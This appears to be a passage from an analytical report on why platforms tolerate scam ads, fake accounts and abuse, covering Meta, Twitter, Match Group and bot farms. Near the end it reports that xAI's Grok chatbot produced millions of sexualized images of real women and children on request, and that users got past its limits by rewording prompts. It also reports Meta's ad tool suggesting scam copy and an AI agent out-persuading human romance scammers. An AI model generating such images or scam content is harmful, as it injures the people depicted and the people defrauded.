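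The table extends monthly figures to six months and halves the yearly figure for China. If the team had removed only scam ads with higher legal risk and made no mistakes, it would have reached the cap after removing about 4 percent of those ads.

Stone said the 0.15 percent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The four fraudulent campaigns partly support his account. They brought in $67 million a month, and Meta removed them even though losing two months of that revenue would have used up almost the whole cap. Meta may have counted a smaller loss, since other advertisers would have bought some of the space. However, the manager in charge told staff to be cautious because "We have specific revenue guardrails", which suggests that the people doing the work treated the figure as a limit.

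A cap of this kind changes which scams a team pursues. Each removal counts against the cap according to how much the advertiser spends, not how much harm the ads do. A team near its cap would therefore do better to remove ten small scammers than one large one, even if the large one defrauded more people.

After presenting Zuckerberg with options in October 2024, Meta executives set out to cut the share of revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 percent to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027. Because Meta's revenue was growing, even 7.3 percent of its 2025 revenue would have been nearly $15 billion. The small reduction planned for 2027 suggests that managers expected to stop cutting well above zero, either because the remaining ads were hard to catch or because they were too valuable to lose.

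### Why Google and TikTok may have been stricter

In April 2025 Meta's staff reviewed online forums where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded, without giving reasons, that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Propellerfish, a consultancy Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that would-be abusers considered Meta's enforcement inconsistent and TikTok's stricter, while Google required thorough identity checks. Google and TikTok did not respond to requests for comment.

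All three companies sell ads, so all three earn money from scammers. If the other two really were stricter, that income can't fully explain Meta's conduct.

Part of the difference may be that Google had already paid for advertiser verification. It announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90 percent of them. Meta got 55 percent of its 2024 revenue from verified advertisers. Its staff recognized that verification would reduce scams, but the company estimated that verifying the remaining advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8 percent, which would have been almost $8 billion in 2024. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70 percent of revenue came from verified advertisers by late 2025.

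Google may also lose more than Meta when users stop trusting its ads, because people can switch search engines in seconds but can't move their friends off Facebook. People who search for a product also have some idea of what they want, while a scam ad in a social feed can reach someone who wasn't shopping. Meta's ad system makes this worse, because people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. TikTok had a different reason to be cautious, since American politicians were trying to force its sale. Its Chinese parent company may also be better at vetting Chinese agencies.

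None of these explanations has been tested, and the comparison itself is uncertain. Fraudsters may prefer Meta for its huge audience and cheap ads, even if its enforcement is no weaker. Platformer notes that no platform reports how common scams are, but it takes Google's removal of 415 million scam ads in 2024, compared with Meta's 134 million in most of 2025, as some evidence that Meta does worse. Google also suspended 39 million advertiser accounts in 2024, three times as many as the year before, according to PPC Land. However, a platform may also remove more scams because it has more of them.

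### Lawsuits and new figures in 2026

Private victims have had little success in court. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the claims. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a judge later dismissed two similar cases, involving nearly $30 million in losses, on the same grounds. These rulings didn't decide whether Meta had done enough about scams. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) covers another case, in which the Consumer Federation of America is contesting Meta's claim to immunity under Section 230.

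Governments pose a larger threat. Santa Clara County wants restitution, civil penalties and an order to stop the alleged practices. In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta showed the ads and also helped to create and target them. This could matter because Section 230 protects a platform only for information that someone else provides. Meta called the suit unfounded and said the attorney general had refused to discuss its work against scams.

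The $1 billion that Meta's staff expected to pay over scam ads now looks low. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that the day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a data privacy case. In August, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a joint settlement with nearly all the states over claims that it designed its platforms to addict children. Neither case concerned scams, but the New Mexico order shows that a single state can win far more than $1 billion from Meta.

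On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam ads that Europeans saw billions of times. The Commission faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post such ads in bulk. If it confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, more than Meta earned in a year from higher-risk scam ads by its own earlier estimate. Meta told the Associated Press that it "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

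Meta has meanwhile published more about its enforcement. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. The 92 percent is a share of the ads Meta caught, so it doesn't show how many Meta missed. Meta publishes the prevalence of violent and graphic content, which was about 0.15 percent on Facebook, but hasn't yet given a comparable figure for scam ads, though it has promised fuller data on scams.

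### What an outsider can check

Leaks like this one are rare, but an assessor can learn a lot about a platform without them. Advertiser checks are the easiest place to start, because anyone can open an advertising account and see what proof of identity the platform requires. Companies also publish verification goals. Meta wants 90 percent of its ad revenue to come from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, with low-risk small businesses making up the rest, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns*. On 2025 revenue, the unverified 10 percent would come to about $20 billion, which is more than Meta's highest estimate of its income from scams and banned goods. The goal will therefore help only if Meta correctly identifies which advertisers are low-risk.

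Test ads provide more direct evidence. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters created ads that offered a return of 10 percent a week and told several resellers that he wanted to break Meta's rules. They set him up with accounts for $30 or less each. The ads began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people, dozens of whom asked for details. He told them he was a reporter and the offer was too good to be true. Meta's software had also suggested new versions of the ads, including one that promised "a proven system" for steady weekly income. After Reuters presented its evidence, Meta took down its public directory of partners and put the program under review.

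A single reporter's test shows that such ads can get through, but not how often. If a platform ran all ten of ten similar test ads, we could be fairly confident that it lets through at least 74 percent of such ads, because a platform with a lower rate would run all ten less than 5 percent of the time. Submitting the same ads to several platforms would also allow a comparison of Meta, Google and TikTok, which the documents lack. An assessor should submit each ad through both an ordinary account and a reseller's, because the difference in results would show how much protection resellers get. In an early test without an agency, Horwitz found that Meta's systems often shut down flagged ads immediately.

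Searching a platform's public ad library is cheaper but less reliable. Meta's staff worked out which words Japanese regulators searched for in its library, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads they found. They later compiled similar keyword lists for other countries. Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta also removed the ads from its platforms. Meta did remove those ads, but a regulator who kept using the same words would still have overestimated how much scam advertising had fallen. An assessor can avoid this by changing the search terms or by asking a panel of users to record the ads they see.

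Platforms usually keep their strike rules secret, but an assessor can estimate them by reporting fraudulent advertisers and recording how long each account survives. Reuters checked five accounts that Meta staff had named in a report on the week's "Scammiest Scammer" and found two still active more than six months later. Resellers' marketing is another clue. One of Meta's Chinese partners promised clients an 80 percent lower chance of suspension than with other agents. The price of a replacement account also matters, because a ban hardly hurts a scammer who can return the same day for $30.

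Staff budgets are evidence of how serious a company is about enforcing its rules. Former employees and job advertisements can show whether the fraud team is growing and whether it needs the sales team's approval to close a large advertiser's account. In early 2023 Meta laid off everyone who handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, and told safety staff to limit their use of its computing resources. Stone said that Meta had since greatly expanded the number of people working on scam ads. Rob Leathern, who once ran that work at Meta, said that a platform can measure violations by each agency and drop the worst offenders (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). An assessor could ask a platform how many agencies it dropped last year and how much revenue they brought in.

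## When abuse raises user or subscriber numbers: bot farms and dating scams

Fake accounts annoy users, so a platform has a reason to delete them, but doing so can also shrink its user count. Fake accounts can make a social network that reports its user numbers to investors look bigger, and a dating site look busier to someone deciding whether to subscribe. Even if the people running them pay it nothing, the platform can gain from how investors and customers respond to the inflated figures.

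### What bot farms sell

A bot farm runs large numbers of fake accounts and sells their activity. Its customers include influencers who want to look popular, political campaigns that want to look widely supported, and scammers. The farm needs phone numbers first, because most platforms text a code to each new user. It gets them from SIM farms, which keep SIM cards in bulk. Software then registers the accounts and uses them to post, follow and like.

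Fake engagement is cheap. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which tracks prices in this trade, cites a NATO research centre's finding that 10 euros could buy 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment cost 50 times as much as a like, probably because it has to fit the post. Language models can now write a fitting comment for almost nothing, so the price gap should shrink.

Platforms publish their own estimates of how many fake accounts remain. Twitter told investors for years that false or spam accounts were fewer than 5 percent of its users, and Meta put them at about 3 percent of Facebook's monthly users in early 2025. These figures estimate prevalence, so they are more useful than Facebook's count of disabled accounts. But each company draws its own sample, decides what counts as fake and benefits from a low estimate. In 2022, Elon Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter,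 arguing in part that it had understated its fake accounts. Twitter replied that outsiders couldn't calculate the figure without its private data.

### Twitter's purge in 2018

Twitter suspended 70 million accounts in May and June 2018, up to 1 million a day, according to Fortune (2018). Its software challenged suspicious accounts, for example by asking for a phone number, and blocked another 50,000 suspected spam accounts a day at sign-up.

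Fortune reported that Twitter's shares fell by nearly 9 percent in midday trading on July 9, after the company confirmed the suspensions, a loss of $3.1 billion in market value. Those figures imply that Twitter had been worth about $34 billion, or roughly $100 for each of its 336 million monthly users. Each user brought in only about $2 of revenue a quarter. A fake account that investors mistake for a person can therefore add far more to a company's market value than it will ever bring in through advertising.

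Twitter's shares fell more sharply on July 27, losing 20.5 percent (Ortutay 2018), when the company reported that monthly users had dropped to 335 million and would drop further. It was the shares' worst day since 2016. The purge was only one cause. Share Talk's *Twitter stock plunges 20.56% after earnings show effects of fake-account purge* reports that Twitter's executives also blamed new European privacy rules and the end of some text-messaging contracts. Oman Observer's *Twitter warns fake account purge to keep erasing users* (2018) adds that the company had put safety work ahead of projects that might have attracted users. Investors were already nervous about social media because Facebook's shares had lost 19 percent the day before.

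Twitter's forecast probably mattered more than the million lost users. Analysts had expected 340 million users in the third quarter, while Twitter's guidance suggested about 330 million, according to Citi Newsroom. At $100 per user, a shortfall of 10 million would be worth $1 billion, but the fall in the share price erased about $7 billion of Twitter's market value. Most of that loss must have reflected wider doubts about Twitter's growth, and one analyst called the fall an overreaction. The smaller fall on July 9 is better evidence of how investors saw the purge, because the purge was the main news that day, although an analyst also downgraded the shares.

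Twitter suspended 70 million accounts but lost only 1 million monthly users. Its finance chief explained that the company had never counted most of the accounts it removed, because they had been inactive for at least 30 days or never got past sign-up. Deleting fake accounts lowers a platform's user number only if they are active and convincing enough to pass as people. Those accounts are also the most useful to scammers and propagandists, so platforms have the strongest incentive to leave the most harmful fake accounts alone.

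Twitter went ahead with the purge even though it expected to lose users. It was under political pressure over Russian interference in the 2016 election, and fake followers had strained its relations with advertisers. The purge did no visible damage to its income. Revenue rose by 24 percent that quarter, and profit reached a record $100 million.

### What a fake account costs

Outsiders can learn something about a platform's defences from what fraudsters pay to get past them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes how researchers at the University of Cambridge track the daily price of text-message verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Buyers get temporary use of a phone number that can receive the platform's code. The researchers collected a year of prices from four sellers. A number typically costs less than 30 cents, according to The Star's *Key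 barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), and one of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, called the costs "absolutely trivial".

The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives averages for some well-known platforms.

| Platform | Average price of one verification |
| --- | --- |
| Facebook, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
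| Amazon | $0.12 |

At these prices, enough phone numbers for 1,000 Facebook accounts cost $80, and verification is just as cheap on Grindr, a dating app. A text-message check may stop someone who earns a fraction of a cent from each account, but it won't stop a romance scammer, who may take thousands of dollars from a single victim.

The prices don't reliably show which platform is strictest. Verifications for WhatsApp and Telegram cost more because other users can see the phone number, so buyers presumably want one that looks local. Prices also rise before national elections, which suggests that they depend on demand as well as on how hard it is to get an account verified.

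A verification price also leaves out how long the account survives. Suppose verifying an account costs 10 cents on each of two platforms, but one deletes a typical bot after a day and the other after 100 days. A bot farm then pays 10 cents per account per day on the first and 0.1 cents on the second. An assessor comparing the platforms should therefore time how long test accounts last or look for the market price of accounts that are already several months old. Market prices are especially useful because they don't come from the platform.

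### Doublespeed, a bot farm with venture funding

Unlike most bot farms, Doublespeed advertises openly. The startup offers customers control of "thousands of social accounts" and is funded by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley. According to 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*, the service clearly breaks the rules of every major social media platform.

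The company runs its accounts from real phones. It calls the method "instrumented human action", according to Futurism's *Spam as Service*, meaning software operates the phones in a way that looks natural to the platforms' algorithms. Its co-founder, Zuhair Lakhani, said the phones were first meant to replace human creators with AI, mainly for marketing, and that many businesses used them for that.

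A hacker later showed that some of these accounts were promoting products, often without disclosing that the posts were advertisements. Schneier's *AI Advertising Company Hacked* quotes a report that describes at least hundreds of such AI-generated accounts. The hacker could take control of more than 1,000 phones and still had access well after reporting the flaw on October 31, 2025. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reports at least one further break-in, in which someone tried to make the accounts post memes calling the investor the "antichrist".

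Like the sellers of romance scam bots, Doublespeed has no commercial reason to police the misuse, because it sells the misuse. Its customers want posts that look like the work of real people, and the viewers those posts mislead are not its customers.

Platforms have mixed incentives. A fake influencer counts as a user, and its videos may keep real people watching. But a brand that pays Doublespeed to promote a product may spend less on official advertising, which would reduce the platform's revenue. Platforms therefore have a stronger reason to fight covert marketing than to fight bots that only add followers, provided they can tell fake influencers from real creators.

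### How fake admirers could sell subscriptions

On a dating site, one convincing message can persuade a free user to pay. In September 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Match Group of profiting from such messages on Match.com. Match Group also owns Tinder, Hinge and dozens of other dating services.

Anyone could create a free profile on Match.com, but only subscribers could read the messages they received. When someone wrote to a free user, Match.com automatically emailed the user "He just emailed you!" with an invitation to subscribe. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that many of these messages came from scammers. It also alleges that up to 25 to 30 percent of the people who registered each day did so to commit scams, and that in some months between 2013 and 2016, accounts Match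 itself had identified as fraudulent started more than half of all instant-message conversations.

The most telling allegation is that when Match's software flagged an account as suspicious, Match held back the account's emails to subscribers until it had reviewed the sender, but let emails to free users through straight away, along with the advertisement to subscribe. The flags were usually right, since Match later confirmed that about 88 percent of the accounts whose messages it withheld were fraudulent.

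This is close to a controlled comparison because the company, scammers and detection software were the same for subscribers and free users. A scam could lead a subscriber not to renew, but it could also lead a free user to subscribe. If the allegation is correct, Match protected the group it stood to lose money on. A less damning explanation is that Match's engineers may have seen no danger in delivering the messages because free users couldn't read them, although those users were exposed to the scam as soon as they paid.

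According to the FTC, Match found that people bought 499,691 subscriptions between June 2016 and May 2018 within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement for a fraudulent message. The FTC also says that in nearly the same period, Match sent free users about 4 million emails that it would have withheld from subscribers. The emails reached about 2.25 million people, and more than 250,000 of them, or about 11 percent, subscribed within a day.

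These figures don't show how many subscriptions the scammers caused, because some of those people would have subscribed that day anyway and others had also received genuine messages. To estimate the effect, we would need the share of similar free users who subscribed on a day without a fraudulent message, which the complaint doesn't give. As a rough upper limit, if scammers caused all 499,691 subscriptions and each was a three-month package at about $24 a month, a price shown in the complaint, Match would have taken in about $36 million over two years, not counting renewals or discounts.

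Match Group denied the allegations. In *Match Responds to FTC lawsuit* (2019), the company said that "Fraud isn't good for business" and accused the FTC of using misleading figures and cherry-picked data. It said it caught 85 percent of potentially improper accounts within four hours and 96 percent within a day.

Both sides' figures could be right. If 25 of every 100 new accounts were fraudulent, about four of them would still be active after four hours and one after a day. A scammer can send many messages in four hours, and each could trigger an advertisement. Quick removal didn't undo the sale either. According to the complaint, someone who subscribed after Match had deleted the scammer found only that the profile was "unavailable".

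Match's argument that fraud is bad for business is reasonable over the long run, because people who meet only scammers will stop paying and warn their friends. But subscribers pay on the first day, and Match sold packages of up to 12 months. A manager judged on this quarter's new subscriptions would see the gain from a fake admirer long before the loss.

### The rulings and the 2025 settlement

In March 2022 Judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed the FTC's two claims about fraudulent messages, ruling that Section 230 protected Match, so the court never decided whether Match had done what the FTC alleged. The FTC had argued that it was challenging only Match's own advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com*. The judge replied that the harmful material was the scammers' messages and that Match's notifications were "content-neutral tools". He noted that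 any message triggered a notification, and that the FTC hadn't accused Match of creating fake accounts or of advertising only the fraudulent messages.

Goldman's *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)* called this a "rare and surprisingly bad loss" for the FTC. Global Dating Insights reported that the judge, citing a recent Supreme Court ruling on the agency's powers, also barred it from recovering the $844 million it wanted for Match's customers. In August 2022 he dismissed the same two claims against a Match subsidiary, according to Mealey's *Judge Again Dismisses 2 FTC Claims Against Match* (2022).

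Investors were no more successful when they sued over Match's fraudulent user counts. Law Street Media's *Court Grants Match Group's Motion to Dismiss Securities Suit* reports that the judge dismissed the case, finding that they had not plausibly shown a significant misstatement or an intent to deceive.

The rest of the FTC's case ended in August 2025, when Match agreed to pay $14 million without admitting the allegations. In 2018, the FTC had offered to settle for $60 million. The FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) requires Match to explain its six-month guarantee, make cancellation simple and stop retaliating against customers who dispute a charge. It has no rule about messages from suspected scammers and does not list Tinder or Hinge among the covered services.

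According to the FTC, Match stopped sending flagged messages to free users in mid-2018. The agency had been investigating since March 2017, so Match may have acted because of the legal threat. But once Section 230 barred the two claims, American law gave Match little reason to keep scammers away from its users.

### Face verification on Tinder and Hinge

Match nevertheless adopted a much stronger check, called Face Check, on Tinder, its largest service. New users must record a short video selfie, which software compares with their profile photos. Match Group's *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025) announced its US rollout in October 2025, when it was already compulsory for new users in seven countries and California. A scammer using stolen photographs can buy a phone number for pennies but will find it much harder to supply a video of a matching face.

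Match has reported several results.

| Where | What Match measured | Reported fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tinder, early markets | Views of profiles later identified as bad actors | Over 60% |
| Tinder, early markets | User reports of bad actors | 40% |
| Tinder, by February 2026 | Interactions with bad actors | Over 50% |
| Tinder, US pilots | Interactions with scam accounts | 70% |
| Hinge, by early 2026 | Interactions with bad actors | 20–30% |

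Most of these figures count only the bad actors that Match later identified. They miss any scammer who fooled both Face Check and Match's other systems, so the true improvement may be smaller. User reports, which don't depend on Match's detection in the same way, fell by 40 percent, which is a large drop but smaller than those in the other Tinder measures.

Removing the scammers seems to have cost Match Group little. Its *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* (2026) says that Face Check had "minimal impact to revenue", and its *Tinder Registrations Returned to Y/Y Growth in March* says the same of Hinge. The company's paying users fell 5 percent in 2025, but revenue per payer rose 5 percent and total revenue was flat. Face Check can't explain much of the fall in payers, since Tinder had been losing users for years and the check reached most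 of the United States only at the end of 2025.

Tinder's long decline may be why Match accepted the extra hurdle at sign-up. A dating app that is losing real people has more to gain from their trust than one that is growing. But Match was also under political pressure. In September 2025, a month before Face Check's American launch, senators Hassan and Blackburn wrote to the company about scams and cited the FTC's old allegations. Match had already launched Face Check in other countries, so the letter can't have been the original reason for it, though it may have sped up the American launch.

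The senators' investigation found that serious problems remained. *Congressional probe faults Match Group* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1.5 million scammers and other bad actors matched with legitimate users on Tinder and Hinge in the first nine months of 2025. On Tinder, the median scammer's profile views rose by more than 700 percent between May 2024 and December 2025. The investigators said Match knew that Tinder showed bad actors' profiles more readily than those of ordinary users. This is probably because scammers choose attractive photographs and the algorithm promotes popular profiles.

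The investigators also said that Tinder had not updated some of its scam-detection models for years, and that Tinder introduced a newer one in early 2026 after they pressed the company. A Match official called the claim about outdated models "false and misleading". Yoel Roth, a senior Match official, said the report mischaracterized the company's investment in safety and that the company had made its largest safety advances in the past year.

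The rise in views per scammer is consistent with Match's figures, because if Face Check kept out most scammers, total views of scam profiles could fall even as each remaining scammer got more. But the views of a typical scammer had risen more than eightfold, so the number of scammers would have had to fall by nearly 90 percent to keep total views level. Match's figures compare exposure with and without Face Check, so they don't show whether Tinder users saw more scammers at the end of 2025 than in early 2024.

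### Romance scams run by language models

Reported losses from romance scams have grown greatly since the period covered by the FTC's lawsuit. Americans reported about $884 million in losses to the FTC and FBI from 2015 to 2017. In 2025 alone, they reported nearly $1.5 billion to the FTC, according to Inland News Today's *Romance scammers are getting harder to catch. The consequences are costly* (2026). Both figures leave out the many victims who never report.

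Language models could increase these losses by replacing the people who write the messages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations and concluded that 87 percent of the labor consisted of structured conversation that a model could take over. They then ran a week-long experiment in which participants exchanged messages with human operators and with an AI agent, without knowing that one was a machine. Participants trusted the agent more, and 46 percent complied with its request, compared with 18 percent for the human operators.

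The study suggests that a scam operation could replace many of its writers with AI without becoming less persuasive. The number of conversations would then depend on how many accounts the operation could open, which makes checks like Face Check more important. The study doesn't show that using AI would increase the amount taken from each victim, because agreeing to a request in an experiment is very different from sending a stranger one's savings.

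A fluent AI agent would also improve a dating app's usage figures. Older fake profiles sent a clumsy message and disappeared, but an agent replies promptly and remembers what its match said, so the match may keep returning to the app for weeks. Until the scammer asks for money, the scam looks the same as a real romance in those figures.

### Would removal lower a number that people watch?

To predict whether a firm will remove this kind of abuse, an assessor can ask whether removing it would lower a number that investors or customers watch. The answer can differ between two kinds of fake account on the same platform.

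| Abuse | Number | Likely effect of removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inactive bots on Twitter | Monthly users | None, since Twitter didn't count them |
| Active bots on Twitter | Monthly users | Falls at once |
| Scam messages to free users of Match.com | New subscriptions | Falls at once |
| Scam messages to Match.com subscribers | Renewals | Rises later |
| Fake influencers on TikTok | Advertising revenue | May rise, if brands buy ads instead |

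The assessor should compare the likely fall in user or subscriber numbers with their normal growth. Twitter's monthly users grew by 2.8 percent in the year before the July 2018 announcement. If 4 percent of them were fake, which was within Twitter's estimate, deleting all the fake accounts at once would have turned that year's growth into a decline. Few people would have noticed the same deletion at a company growing by 30 percent a year.

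A platform's incentive to remove fake accounts also depends on how many have built up. A platform that deletes them every day never has to report a sudden drop in users, because the fakes never enter the count. If it ignores them for years, it has to report the loss in a single quarter when it finally removes them, and the loss grows the longer it waits. A firm with a large backlog therefore has a reason to keep putting off the clean-up, even if its managers would have preferred never to let the fakes in.

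A company can reduce the conflict by reporting a different number. In 2019 Twitter replaced monthly users with a narrower count of daily users who could see its ads. Match now highlights "Sparks", the number of Tinder users who have what it calls six-way conversations, and uses it as a proxy for real connection. Dormant profiles can't raise this number, but an AI agent that chats with hundreds of people could. An assessor should ask whether Match leaves out conversations with accounts it later bans, and whether it corrects figures it has already published.

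## When the victims are outsiders: reputation and AI-made sexual images

A woman whose photograph a stranger turns into a fake nude may never have used the AI model that made it. If so, she has no subscription to cancel, and by the earlier calculation a platform that responds only to pressure from customers would make no effort to protect her. The usual reply is that a scandal costs a firm money even when the victims aren't customers, because other people hear about it. Economists have tested this by measuring how a company's share price changes when news of its wrongdoing comes out.

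### Measuring a reputational loss

An event study measures how much further a company's shares fall on bad news than the market's movement would explain. Suppose a company is worth £1 billion and its shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day a regulator announces a penalty, the market falls by 1 percent, so we would expect the shares to fall by 1.2 percent, but they fall by 4 percent. The extra 2.8 percent, called the abnormal return, comes to £28 million. If the company has to pay a £2 million fine and £3 million in compensation, the other £23 million is its reputational loss, roughly what investors expect the scandal to cost it in future business.

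The method works best when all the news arrives at once. American cases often come out over several years, as rumors, investigations, penalties and lawsuits. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) used British cases because the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally kept quiet until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty. Private lawsuits rarely followed.

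They began with 341 announcements from January 2001 to January 2011 and kept the 40 that concerned listed companies, had not leaked, gave the full penalty and did not coincide with other news about the company. They used the previous 260 trading days to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then measured the abnormal return over three days, starting the day before the announcement.

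The table gives averages as a share of the company's value.

| Who was harmed | Abnormal return | Fine | Compensation | Abnormal return after adding back the payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| Third parties (14 cases) | +0.24% | 0.19% | None | +0.43% |
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |

Across all 40 cases, reputational losses averaged about nine times the fines, which is the paper's best-known result. Where the company had harmed its customers or investors, the loss was about 18 times the fine, or seven times the fine and compensation together. Where it had harmed outsiders, the company suffered no measurable reputational loss, even though the fines were larger.

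There are only 14 outsider cases, and their results vary enough that the true reputational loss could be nearly 2 percent, although the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. Half of the 14 were failures to report transactions to the regulator, which few people outside finance would have noticed or minded. The most relevant cases are four fines on banks for weak controls against money laundering, because those banks had failed to police misuse by their own clients, but four cases are too few to analyze separately.

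Pollution is a better test of public anger, since the harm is easy to see and often falls on strangers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. Companies with larger penalties lost more. This suggests that investors expected the companies to pay penalties but lose few customers.

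The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report. It documented fines for only 148 of them, according to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of the paper. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and got the same result, and they again found no significant reputational loss in more recent cases. Legal penalties, the one thing that did cost polluters money, had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value, which made them a weaker deterrent. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check.

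Reputational penalties may be small when the victims are outsiders. Wehrly explains in *CEJS Fellowship Summary* that the total penalty a company expects should equal the harm it causes, so legal penalties need to be larger where reputational ones are small.

These studies cover listed companies that were caught, mostly in finance and polluting industries. Companies with a lot to lose from harming outsiders may avoid doing so and never enter the sample. Others may fix problems so quickly that investors don't worry. The studies therefore can't rule out that reputation prevents some harm to outsiders, but they do show that once such harm becomes public, investors don't expect customers to punish the company. Unlike users of a social network, who may see the victim's face, oil and banking customers also rarely see who was hurt.

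### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has a public account on the social network X, which xAI also owned in late December 2025. At that time, users began replying to photographs of women and children with requests that Grok remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly.

Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days to January 8, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. Three groups estimated how many were sexual.

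| Who estimated | What they examined | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The New York Times | 525,000 images, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | At least 41% showed sexualized women, or 1.8 million images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 | 65% showed sexualized men, women or children, or 3 million images |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

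The first two rows come from Conger and colleagues and the third from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. It also counts people in swimwear. None of the three measured consent, so we don't know how many of the people pictured had agreed to the images.

The center also estimated that about 23,000 images sexualized children. It found 101 such images in its sample, and each sampled image represented about 230 on X. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the calculation used a total of 4.6 million images. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could put it outside that range.

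Some of the women had accounts on X, but they were still bystanders, since leaving would not have protected them.

X did not visibly lose users over the images. On January 6 its head of product announced that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention Grok, and other news may explain part of the surge. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Even if he had no such plan, xAI had little commercial reason to act quickly.

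### What made xAI act

X first put the responsibility on users, and restrictions on Grok itself came later. In a statement quoted by Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as if they had uploaded it.

| When | What changed | Who was pressing | What the change left open |
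| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 8 | Only paying users could make images through Grok's X account | Victims and several governments | Subscribers could carry on |
| January 14 | Grok's X account stopped putting real people in revealing clothes | Regulators, foreign governments and US senators | Grok's own app and website |
| After a threat from Apple in January | xAI tightened the Grok app | Apple | Users could get past some limits by rewording requests |
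| By October | X blocked pornography consistently for users who had not proved their age | Ofcom, the British regulator | Ofcom was still investigating X's handling of illegal content |

The January 8 restriction greatly reduced the number of images, but it also gave people who still wanted them a reason to pay xAI. Meta's surcharge on suspected scammers similarly made those scammers more valuable to Meta.

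By the time X went further on January 14, governments had begun to act. Ofcom had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) notes that Indonesia and Malaysia had announced blocks on Grok and that the British prime minister had condemned the images. In *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, a statement from Senator Ron Wyden's office, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores.

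Apple did not remove either app, but it privately threatened removal. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* (2026) describes a letter in which Apple told the senators it had found that both apps broke its rules. Apple rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After a second round, it accepted X's changes but rejected Grok's, then approved a later version of Grok. X's earlier approval fits what Conger and colleagues saw on January 22, when Grok's X account mostly refused requests for bikinis but its app and website still made sexual images in private.

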